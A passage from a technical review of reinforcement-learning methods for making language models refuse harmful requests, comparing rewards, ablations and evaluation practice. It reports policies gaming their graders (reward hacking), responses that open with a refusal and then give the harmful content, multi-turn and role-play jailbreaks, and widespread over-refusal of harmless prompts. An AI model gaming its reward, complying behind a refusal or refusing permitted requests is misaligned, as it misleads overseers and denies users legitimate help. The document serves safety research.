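Finer scoring alone can't teach a model to recover from a harmful opening it never writes, because there are no such responses to score. The developer has to start some training responses partway through a harmful answer. Young proposes a bonus for returning to a refusal from such a point. The bonus raises the log-odds of recovery by a fixed amount at each position. If the starting model recovers 1% of the time, raising the log-odds by 5 increases this to 60%. This result describes the ideal policy, and Young doesn't test it experimentally.

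Supervised training can teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on refusals that follow 50 tokens of harmful text. When an attacker supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% after training on ordinary refusals. A policy-gradient version would sample continuations of the same harmful openings and score those continuations. But as Young acknowledges, stopping midway is sometimes worse than finishing the answer with proper context.

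### Credit across a conversation

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several turns, so that each reply becomes part of the next prompt. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a small risk per turn adds up. If each turn has a 5% chance of failure, at least one of ten turns will fail 40% of the time. A policy gradient with one reward for the whole conversation would also give every reply the same advantage, so it would penalize a harmless first answer as much as a dangerous sixth one.

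TRACE does not divide credit between turns. It trains on 400 single requests, each with a safe and a rejected response, and tests whether the result carries over to conversations. It is also an offline method, closer to DPO than to REINFORCE, but it borrows the idea of a return from reinforcement learning. For each token of the safe response, it compares the probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with that under a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed, $\pi_{\text{abl}}$:

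$$r_j = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}, \qquad G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a discount, normally 0.5. Tokens with a higher return $G_j$ get more weight in the imitation loss. Suppose the three values of $r_j$ in "I cannot help" are 0.6, 1.0 and 0. The returns are then 1.1, 1.0 and 0. "I" gets more credit than "cannot" because its return also includes half the value for "cannot", which follows it. On the rejected response, TRACE lowers the probability of both selected tokens and likely alternatives to them. A penalty on the size of the gradient limits damage to the model's other abilities.

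The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. Attack success is the average over seven multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal is measured on XSTest:

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 5.5 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 10.2 |
| TRACE, weakest penalty | 31.3 | 12.2 |
| TRACE, default | 27.1 | 17.2 |
| TRACE, strongest penalty | 23.6 | 47.5 |

TRACE roughly halved attack success, but its default setting tripled over-refusal. The weakest penalty seems a better tradeoff, because the model trained with it loses four points of attack resistance and refuses only slightly more than the DPO model. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any version, so they would not have revealed the over-refusal.

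Attack success depended heavily on the discount $\lambda$. It was 43.6% at $\lambda = 0$, which scores each token only on its own contrast, 27.1% at 0.5, and 40.3% at 0.9. Li and colleagues chose their settings using the same attacks on which they report results, so the benefit of $\lambda = 0.5$ is probably somewhat overstated. The return also tends to favour early tokens, so TRACE strengthens the start of a refusal more than it extends protection further into the response.

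TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of five models and seven attacks, though the X-Teaming attack still succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B. But the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-27B have identical figures for all seven attacks, and one rival method has identical figures on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.6-27B for six of the seven, which suggests copying errors. The comparisons between versions of TRACE are more reliable because they don't depend on these figures.

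### What finer scoring costs

The most obvious drawback of scoring parts of a response is the extra computation. TARS scored about 48,000 responses in all. If each had ten sentences, scoring them separately would take 480,000 judgements. Estimating the expected reward after each sentence by sampling eight continuations would take 3.84 million further samples. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) notes that the computation needed for such sampling grows in proportion to the number of points scored. Paying people to label each sentence would cost even more. A developer can save work by scoring a few longer segments, a compromise that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes, or by deriving token scores from an existing reward model.

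Local judgements are also less reliable. "Heat the mixture gently" is fine in a recipe but dangerous in instructions for a weapon, so a grader has to see the surrounding text. Even with that context, a grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences will flag something in about 18% of harmless ten-sentence responses, if its errors are independent. *Unlocking Token Rewards* recommends a smaller $\alpha$ when the step-level grader is unreliable, or an $\alpha$ that grows during training. *Skip-Connected Rollouts* warns that, over long runs, the instability may outweigh the benefit of finer scores.

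Each local score also gives the policy something new to exploit. If safe sentences earn points, the policy can offset a harmful sentence by padding the response with safe ones. If only bad sentences lose points, the policy scores best by saying nothing, as Zhou and colleagues found. A policy might also split dangerous instructions into steps that each look harmless. The developer therefore still needs a score for the whole response. The method of Hu, Zhu and colleagues keeps the sign and average of the response's advantage, so token scores can redistribute the penalty within a harmful response but can't turn it into a reward.

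## Testing the result and finding which settings matter

Developers need a separate safety test of the finished model, because the reward can rise during training without the model becoming safer. The policy may only have learned to get high scores from the grader. Working out which setting produced an improvement is harder, since changing one setting often alters several things at once.

### What a sound test includes

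The test prompts should include plainly harmful requests, adversarial versions of them, ordinary harmless requests and borderline ones. Borderline prompts are most informative when each is paired with a harmful one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (*DeShortcut-Align*, 2026) took 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had a language model write a harmless request using the most sensitive words from each. A 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, trained with ordinary GRPO, resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. The model had mostly learned to react to vocabulary, which testing on the harmful prompts alone would not have revealed.

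Test conditions should match the way people will use the model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 with written reasoning switched on and off. With the same weights, reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. They judged the visible reasoning separately from the answer, since the reasoning can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. They also reported how often the model gave an answer at all, because a missing answer is not a refusal. Their training method puts a safety instruction in the prompt, but they removed it for testing because users of an open model may not include it.

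The judge used to test a model should not be the one that supplied the reward in training. Latif and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge for both training and testing their repaired model, so some of the measured gain may be specific to that judge.

Even a separate grader can exaggerate an improvement. Liu, Sun and colleagues compared the safety classifier Llama Guard with human experts on a sample of 150 test cases. Llama Guard classified 54.0% of the untrained model's responses as safe, while the experts classified 64.7% as safe. For the trained model, both figures were 99.3%. The improvement was therefore about 45 percentage points according to Llama Guard and 35 according to the experts. A human review of only the trained model's responses would have missed this discrepancy.

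Large differences between models usually remain when the judge changes, but small ones may not. Chen and colleagues scored nine versions of Qwen3-8B with Llama-Guard-3, GPT-6 and human annotators. Their method had a safety error of about 2% with all three, compared with 15.5% to 16.8% for GRPO. But Llama-Guard-3 rated a model fine-tuned with SafePath slightly worse than the untrained model, while GPT-6 and the annotators rated it slightly better.

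Tests should measure how severe unsafe responses are as well as how many there are. A count alone would rank ten mildly insulting jokes as worse than five detailed sets of instructions for a weapon. A scale from 1 (no real help with the harmful request) to 5 (complete help), like the one Latif and colleagues use in their reward, would also work in a test. Testing should also cover mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation, because safety training can damage abilities that safety benchmarks don't measure.

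### What 10 unsafe responses in 500 can show

Suppose a model gives 10 unsafe responses to 500 independently chosen harmful prompts. The observed rate $\hat p$ is 2%, but another set of prompts might have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, which Latif and colleagues use, gives a range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

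With $n = 500$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the centre is 2.37% and the half-width 1.28 points, so the interval runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. The formula also works with no failures: zero unsafe responses in 500 gives an interval from 0 to 0.8%, so a model with a perfect score could still fail on one in every 130 prompts. The release test in HC-RLHF similarly requires an upper bound, not just the average, to be within the limit.

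If one model gives 10 unsafe responses to 500 prompts and a second gives 20 to a different 500, the difference of 2 points has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 4.1, which just includes zero. Using the same prompts for both models can make a difference much easier to detect, because only the prompts on which the models differ matter. If the second model fails on the same 10 prompts as the first and on 10 more, all ten differences are in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times. If the models fail on entirely different prompts, the split is 10 to 20, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. With separate prompt sets, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 prompts per model.

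The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled, not for the judge's errors. Sampling ten responses to each of 50 prompts also gives 500 responses, but they carry less information because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, about five of the ten failures are mistakes.

Training runs also vary by chance. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with three random seeds, which determine things like the order of the data. They did this only for supervised fine-tuning. On 250 WildJailbreak prompts, the defence success rates were 86.8%, 87.2% and 79.2% with standard fine-tuning, and 74.4%, 85.2% and 79.6% with their own method. A team that ran only the first seed would have concluded that the new method lowers the success rate by about 12 points, although there was no drop with the third seed.

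Results also depend on when training stops. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model, on the safety benchmark AILuminate. It gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of the prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% after the final reinforcement-learning stage. Testing several checkpoints reveals such changes, but reporting only the best one makes a method look better than it is. Liu, Sun and colleagues avoid this by choosing checkpoints using 5% of their prompts, which appear in neither training nor the benchmarks.

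### Comparing two rewards fairly

To compare two rewards, a developer should start both runs from the same model and use the same prompts, update rule and number of samples. The number of samples is ambiguous, because eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and two to each of 4,000 both make 8,000 responses. The total compute should include the grader's, which may exceed the policy's if the grader writes out its reasoning. Both rewards should also get the same amount of tuning, or the comparison will favour the one its developers worked on longer.

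The distance from the starting model, measured as KL divergence, is easier to overlook. Multiplying every score by the same number adds no information, but it can make a reward look much better. Suppose a model gives a safe and an unsafe response to some prompt equally often. Reward A scores them 1 and 0, and reward B scores them 2 and 0. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the safe response by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the scores:

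| Reward | $\beta$ | Unsafe responses | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 11.9% | 0.33 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.60 |
| A | 0.25 | 1.8% | 0.60 |

Scaling up a reward weakens the KL penalty, because for any positive factor $a$, maximising $\mathbb{E}[a r] - \beta\,\text{KL}$ is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[r] - (\beta/a)\,\text{KL}$. Halving $\beta$ for reward A gives exactly the same policy as reward B, even though B seems far safer when both use the same $\beta$.

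When the KL penalty is in the loss, multiplying every reward by the same positive constant has no effect on GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. However, this division gives the penalty an effective weight of $\beta\sigma$ in the reward's own units, so the weight differs between rewards whose scores are spread differently. Such differences are common. Jiang and colleagues note that safety classifiers tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, while judges that reason before scoring often give much less extreme ones. Switching between them therefore changes the strength of the training as well as the information in the reward.

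The remedy is to train models with each reward at several values of $\beta$ and compare those that have moved equally far from the starting model. Plotting the models' rates of unsafe responses against their rates of over-refusal also gives a trade-off curve for each reward. One reward is clearly better if its curve shows fewer unsafe responses at every level of over-refusal. If the curves cross, the better reward depends on how much over-refusal the developer will accept.

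A single result per method often can't show which method is better. Liu, Sun and colleagues compare their 7B model with one trained by TARS. Their model resisted 97.1% of harmful prompts and refused 31.0% of harmless ones, while the TARS model resisted 79.0% and refused 12.3%. Each model is better on one measure, and a different prompt mix might give either model results like the other's. The TARS experiments used five prompt mixes per method, which made it possible to compare curves instead of single points.

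### Safety Instincts: confidence as the reward

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for its own confidence instead of using a grader. The ablations of this method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), include controls that most safety papers lack.

SIRL measures confidence by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one token. The reward is the negative of the average entropy over the response:

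$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The idea comes from 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four instruction-tuned models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average entropy was 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones, and the other three models showed gaps in the same direction. Shen and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training made refusals highly practised, while a jailbreak pushes the model into less familiar text.

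The two groups overlap considerably, though. Across the four models, their mean entropies differ by 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations. If the entropies were normally distributed, a random safe response would have lower entropy than a random harmful one only 66% to 76% of the time. Training can still work with such a noisy signal because it averages over many comparisons.

SIRL trains with GRPO on prompts from the Safe RLHF project's data, without using any of the labels. It samples four responses per prompt, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a KL weight of 0.001, and stops after 30 steps of 512 prompts, about 15,000 prompts in all. The ablation keeps the training method and changes the reward. The perplexity reward favours responses whose sampled tokens had high probability. Defence success is the average over 20 jailbreak methods, and MATH is accuracy on competition problems, both in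 percent:

| Reward | Defence, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | Defence, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.3 | 49.0 | 84.7 | 66.3 |
| Low entropy (SIRL) | 99.1 | 51.2 | 98.7 | 66.4 |
| Low perplexity | 98.7 | 50.8 | 97.6 | 65.5 |
| Random | 85.2 | 48.6 | 84.9 | 60.7 |
| High entropy (SIRL reversed) | 72.1 | 45.3 | 76.3 | 56.2 |

The random reward hardly changed defence success, so training on these prompts isn't enough by itself. It also lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 5.6 points, although the paper calls its impact negligible. Reversing the reward made both models less safe, which is good evidence that confidence causes the gain. The perplexity reward worked almost as well as the original, so the exact measure of confidence matters little.

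The KL sweep on the Llama model shows how far the penalty can weaken this effect:

| KL weight $\beta$ | Defence success | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | reasoning (BBH) fell 5.6 points, coding (HumanEval) 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | BBH 71.3, HumanEval 61.0 |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | BBH 71.6, HumanEval 61.3 |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | none reported |

Changing the penalty within the range 0.001 to 0.005 makes little difference. Doubling it from 0.005 to 0.01 raises the share of successful attacks from 1.7% to 6.4%. This nearly fourfold increase is easy to miss when results are reported as defence rates. A developer who tried only 0.01 would have underestimated how well the reward works.

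The safety results have a serious gap because Shen and colleagues count refusals as successes and use no over-refusal benchmark. Performance in ordinary conversation stayed close to the starting level, so the SIRL model can't have refused everything, but it could have refused many borderline requests without lowering that score. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that longer training makes models refuse harmless questions. The main results also omit severity, because they record only whether each response counted as a successful defence and not the judges' ratings from 1 to 10.

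SIRL also beat reinforcement learning with an external reward model, which achieved a defence rate of only 87.8% on the Llama model. This comparison of rewards isn't fair, because the two runs probably ended at different points on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. On Qwen2.5-7B, the external reward made the model better at conversation than SIRL did, with a win rate of 56.3% against 47.7%. Attacks tailored to the trained model were more successful. Under one of them, a random search for effective prompts, the two Qwen models had defence rates between 71% and 89%, below the figure of over 89% in the paper's abstract.

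### What a confidence reward can and cannot teach

A confidence reward can make a model act more consistently on what it has already learned. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies such rewards on reasoning problems, including rewards for low entropy and for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. It shows that they all sharpen the model's initial preferences. If a model gives the same answer to a question 60% of the time, rewarding the majority answer pushes that share towards 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

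All four of SIRL's starting models had already had safety training, so their confident responses to harmful prompts were mostly refusals. The same reward could make a model without that training more confident in its harmful answers. The reward also wouldn't correct harmful answers that the earlier training missed if the model already gives them fluently.

Confidence also doesn't distinguish justified refusals from needless ones, because "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" is predictable text after almost any prompt. Suppose the four responses to the question about car thieves have entropies of 1.1 for the full answer, 0.3 for the bare refusal, 0.7 for the refusal with useful alternatives and 1.0 for the partial answer. The figures are invented, but their order is plausible. The RLOO advantages are then −0.43, 0.63, 0.10 and −0.30, so the update favours the bare refusal over the one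 with alternatives. The same entropies would produce the same update if the question were completely harmless. A simple check would be to compare the entropies of refusals and good answers on XSTest's safe prompts before any training. If refusals have lower entropy on those prompts too, SIRL will cause over-refusal unless something else in the training prevents it.

Training for too long is another risk. He et al. found that performance first rose and then fell with every reward of this kind, and that the timing of the fall depended mainly on the starting model, not on the settings. The pattern is milder in SIRL, where mathematics scores improve at first and then decline as the model becomes more cautious. A possible reason, offered by Jia et al., is that a model that has become too certain may stop exploring alternative solutions. In their experiments, supervised safety training reduced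 the entropy of a model's reflective steps on mathematics problems from 3.12 to 2.73, and its reasoning got worse. Reinforcement learning with an external reward left the entropy at 3.00 and preserved more of the reasoning.

Confidence is therefore most useful for strengthening a model that already refuses the right things, and using it takes few resources. Combining confidence with a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts seems a sensible next step, but SIRL doesn't test this.

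### One reward with PPO and GRPO

*DeShortcut-Align* compares update rules while holding the reward fixed. GPT-4o scores responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless prompts for helpfulness. A response gets zero if its reasoning is badly formatted or its text is repetitive or garbled. PPO and GRPO both use this reward, with four responses per prompt and a policy learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

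The method adds two things to either rule. The first is a set of harmless prompts built from alarming words. To find those words, the software masks each word of a harmful prompt in turn and measures how much the probability of a refusal changes. The second is a *consistency loss*, which trains the model to give the same safe response without the chat template, the markers that chat software adds to every request to separate the user's text from the model's. Without this training, a model can learn to refuse only when it sees those markers.

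These are the results for the 7B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, in percent. Defence is the average over three benchmarks, and the next column gives the number of points it loses when the template is missing:

| Training | Defence | Loss without template | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| PPO | 98.2 | 17.4 | 79.3 |
| GRPO | 99.9 | 6.5 | 74.3 |
| PPO with DeShortcut-Align | 94.7 | 5.7 | 34.7 |
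| GRPO with DeShortcut-Align | 97.1 | 3.6 | 31.0 |

Changing the update rule affects over-refusal much less than changing the data and the loss. Models trained with GRPO refused harmless prompts 5 percentage points less often than those trained with PPO, but with only 300 test prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance. Adding DeShortcut-Align cut over-refusal by more than 40 points with either rule. Plain PPO and GRPO also had nearly the same scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and code, both averaging 63.9%.

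GRPO's greater robustness to a missing template looks more substantial, but it comes from one run of each rule. Liu, Sun and colleagues use the same reward for both models but don't match how far each moves from the starting model, so the strength of the training isn't controlled.

Their ablation with GRPO removes each of the two additions in turn. Without the specially built harmless prompts, over-refusal was 70.0%, compared with 31.0% for the full method. Without the consistency loss, over-refusal was 28.7%, but defence fell by 12.9 points when the template was missing, compared with 3.6 points for the full method. Each addition therefore mainly fixes the problem it was designed for. Over-refusal is still high with both, so the method reduces the model's dependence on alarming words but doesn't remove it.

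### Samples per prompt, normalisation and learning rate

The most relevant ablation of the number of samples per prompt comes from *BiasGRPO* (2026), which trains models to show less social bias. Increasing the number from two to four and then eight improved truthfulness and the results on every bias benchmark, though the gain at eight was slight on one bias benchmark.

Larger groups also take more computation, so the best size depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses on mathematics with 7B models. Groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss for the same number of distinct prompts. For the same amount of computation, smaller groups were better at low budgets and larger ones at high budgets. Safety teams often have few good prompts and a grader that needs little computation, which favours large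 groups, but a judge that needs much more could reverse that.

Another option is to sample many responses and train on only some of them. Chen and colleagues pair the best response in each group with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, then keep the pairs with the largest gaps. Keeping 75% of the responses gave the best results on three sizes of Qwen3, while keeping 25% generally made safety and reasoning worse. On the 8B model, removing this filter from their full method raised the average safety error from 1.9% to 5.4%.

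Normalisation seems to matter less than its prominence in the literature suggests. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) varies GRPO's formula one step at a time on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. The version without division by response length or standard deviation reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two seeds, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The gain is about as large as the difference between the seeds. In another of the paper's experiments, with no worked examples in the prompt, the improvement from training differed sevenfold between two seeds, so a single run could have given a misleading estimate of how much training helps.

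Chen and colleagues tested two GRPO variants on safety, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO, which are designed to help when all responses in a group get similar scores. On Qwen3-8B, their safety error rates were 16.1% and 16.5%, compared with 15.5% for GRPO. These differences are smaller than the variation between judges. The same GRPO model's error rate ranged from 15.5% to 16.8% depending on which judge scored it.

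The evidence on learning rates is the thinnest. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which also uses school mathematics, training was steadier at a rate of $10^{-6}$, but a higher rate reached higher accuracy. This result may be a poor guide to safety training, where refusal is easy to learn and a high rate could produce over-refusal before the helpfulness reward has much effect. SIRL and DeShortcut-Align used rates that differ by a factor of five, but neither reports an ablation of the rate. A safety team should probably start near $10^{-6}$ and check over-refusal at several checkpoints before raising it.

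The table brings these results together with the most useful ablations from earlier sections:

| Setting | Effect found | Study | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful prompts | a higher share makes models safer but increases over-refusal | Kim and colleagues; Mu and colleagues | strong: same direction with GRPO and PPO |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | over-refusal 31.0% with them, 70.0% without | Liu, Sun and colleagues | fairly strong: direct ablation, and the full method also helped other models |
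| Amount of supervised warm-up | a light warm-up gave better trade-offs than a heavy one | Kim and colleagues | moderate: whole curves, but one small model |
| Confidence as the reward | defence rose from 84.3% to 99.1%; reversing the reward lowered it to 72.1% | Shen and colleagues | strong for refusing harmful prompts; over-refusal not measured |
| KL weight | defence 98.3% at 0.005 and 93.6% at 0.01; abilities fell at 0.0001 | Shen and colleagues | moderate: one model and one reward |
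| KL penalty on harmless prompts | removing it raised over-refusal from 1.2% to 6.6% | Chen and colleagues | moderate: direct ablation on one model |
| Weights on written rules | fitted weights taught the refusal style with less over-refusal than hand-set ones | Mu and colleagues | moderate: small model, PPO, grader shared with training |
| Samples per prompt | eight beat four and two; the best number depends on compute | *BiasGRPO*; *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | moderate: bias and mathematics, not refusal of harmful requests |
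| Share of samples kept | 75% was best; 25% was generally harmful | Chen and colleagues | moderate: three sizes of one model family |
| PPO or GRPO with the same reward | similar over-refusal; GRPO depended less on the chat template | Liu, Sun and colleagues | weak: one run each, distance from the starting model not matched |
| Normalisation | no clear gain from changing GRPO's formula | *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*; Chen and colleagues | weak to moderate: small differences, few seeds |
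| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ was steadier; a higher rate was more accurate | *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* | weak for safety: mathematics only |

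## How the training goes wrong and how it shows

A run can fail even with sensible settings. The policy may exploit errors in the reward, behave safely only when prompts use familiar wording, learn to satisfy its grader rather than to be safe, or lose its safe behavior in later training.

### When the reward rises and the responses get worse

A reward model or judge only approximates what the developer wants, so the policy gradient also strengthens responses that the grader overrates. The usual sign is that training reward rises while an independent judge's ratings fall. Averages can hide the problem. For example, if training limits the average harm score, very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

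Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, provoked this failure deliberately in models that read images as well as text. The policy had to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A second also looked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for details of the image. A much larger model, which played no part in this training, judged how many responses exploited the reward, in percent:

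| Reward | 2B model, clear prompts | 2B model, ambiguous prompts | 32B model, clear prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6 | 48.1 | 18.3 |
| Form and answer keywords | 25.5 | 30.6 | 11.9 |
| Form, answer keywords and image keywords | 27.7 | 36.7 | 14.1 |

With the form-only reward, the 2B model's reward rose steadily while the quality of its responses fell by about one point on a ten-point scale. Larger models exploited the reward less, but the judge still rated 54.9% of the 32B model's responses worse than those from before reinforcement learning. The image check worsened the problem because the policy could pass it by naming objects without using the image properly. Exploitation was also more common on ambiguous prompts, where an accurate reward matters most for safety training.

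A developer can test whether the reward itself is causing the damage by taking only the responses that score higher than the starting model's responses to the same prompts and having an independent judge count the bad ones. If bad responses are more common in this group than overall, the reward gains are going disproportionately to bad responses. Yao and colleagues found this pattern with the first two rewards, at both 2B and 32B.

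Yao and colleagues also compared update rules under an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Exploitation reached 67% to 68% with RLOO and 48% to 53% with GRPO. With DAPO, a GRPO variant with separate clipping limits for increases and decreases, it fell from 67.2% in the 2B model to 45.5% in the 8B model. They conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when the reward is doubtful, but its lower exploitation may be partly due to slower training. If one response in eight contains the phrase, that response's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO, so RLOO takes much larger steps at the same learning rate. A fair comparison would use models that have moved the same distance from the starting model.

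A flaw in the grader does no harm until the policy samples responses that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used GRPO to train policies against a language-model judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. Exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. But a policy that the researchers had not primed with exploitable patterns wrote only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw. A developer can therefore sample from the starting model before training and check responses with surprisingly high scores by hand. Any flaws that these responses already exploit are the most urgent to fix.

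Ordinary benchmarks can miss exploitation. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama with the yes-or-no reward, attack success on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, but the harm their judge confidently missed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The amount of such harm matters more than its share of all remaining harm. With the probability reward, the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses in the main run on Llama. In most runs its share still grew, because training removed the harm the judge could detect faster than the harm it couldn't.

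The choice of independent judge matters too. Lee and colleagues also used WildGuard's harm probability as the reward, and in one run missed harm, as measured by a second judge, rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the missed responses opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content anyway. Qwen3Guard, their main independent judge, labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Independent judges can also flag harmless responses. In an audit of two runs with Jev as the training judge, people read responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, and found only 13.3% of them harmful. A developer should therefore use at least two judges that the policy hasn't trained against, and have people read the responses on which the judges disagree.

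### Limiting updates when the reward model is unreliable

If the reward model gets the sign of a response's advantage wrong, training reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, which estimates how easily each sign could flip and adjusts the update accordingly.

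The reward model's final layer computes the score $w \cdot h_j + b$ from the internal features $h_j$ of response $j$. With the group's average reward as the baseline, $b$ cancels, and the advantage is

$$A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the features in the group. If slightly different training had produced final-layer weights $w'$ instead of $w$, the advantage would differ by at most $\|w' - w\|\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The sign therefore can't flip until the weights have changed by

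$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the reward-model error the developer wants to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.4, but the first lies at a distance of 2 from the group's average features and the second at a distance of 8. Dividing advantage by distance gives $\Delta_j$ values of 0.2 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the multipliers are 0.5 and −1, so the first advantage shrinks to 0.2 and the second becomes −0.4. The second response differs from the others in many ways that the reward model barely scores, so a small error in the reward model could reverse the sign of its advantage.

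A negative multiplier reverses the update, though Ono and colleagues describe this as down-weighting. They set $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction of the responses falls below it. In one experiment that fraction was 0.4, so training reversed the reward model's signal for 40% of the responses.

They tested the method on summaries and general instructions, not on safety. A separate model stood in for human judgement and compared the responses with human-written references. The table gives win rates in percent. "GRPO variant" is GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and BSPO is a rival method that changes how the reward model is trained:

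| Training | Summaries, Pythia-1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO variant | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On general instructions, the GRPO variant made both models worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved them and added almost no training time. But Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using win rates from the same independent judge, so a developer without such a judge would probably see smaller gains.

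SignCert-PO detects a reward model's fragile judgements but not its confident mistakes, which limits its value for safety. If a reward model consistently scores refusals well above other responses, even on harmless prompts, small changes to its final layer won't flip the signs, and SignCert-PO will leave most of the over-refusal in place.

### Why a stronger KL penalty isn't enough

The usual remedy for exploitation is a stronger KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the starting model but doesn't correct its direction. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a harmful response and 0.8 to a good one. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the harmful response over the good one by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. At $\beta = 1$, the factor is only about 1.2, but the odds still move towards the harmful response. A stronger penalty also weakens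 the changes that the developer wants.

Stopping early has a similar limitation. In the experiment with Pythia-1B, the GRPO variant's independently judged quality peaked at a KL of about 100 and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. Even stopping exactly at the peak would have given a worse model than SignCert-PO did. But SignCert-PO still needs the penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$, quality collapsed with both methods, but at 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than the GRPO variant.

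### Safety that depends on wording or format

A policy can learn to refuse a harmful request in the form it saw during training but still comply when the same request is presented as a story or role-play. This problem is related to safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of the response, but here the weakness is in how the policy processes the prompt. It shows up as a large gap between the model's accuracy on individual prompts and the share of requests it handles correctly in every version.

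Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to close this gap with Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR). They write several prompts for each underlying request. Some are *anchors*, such as multiple-choice questions, whose answers a program can check. The others are open-ended, often with jailbreak wording, and a language model judges the answers less reliably.

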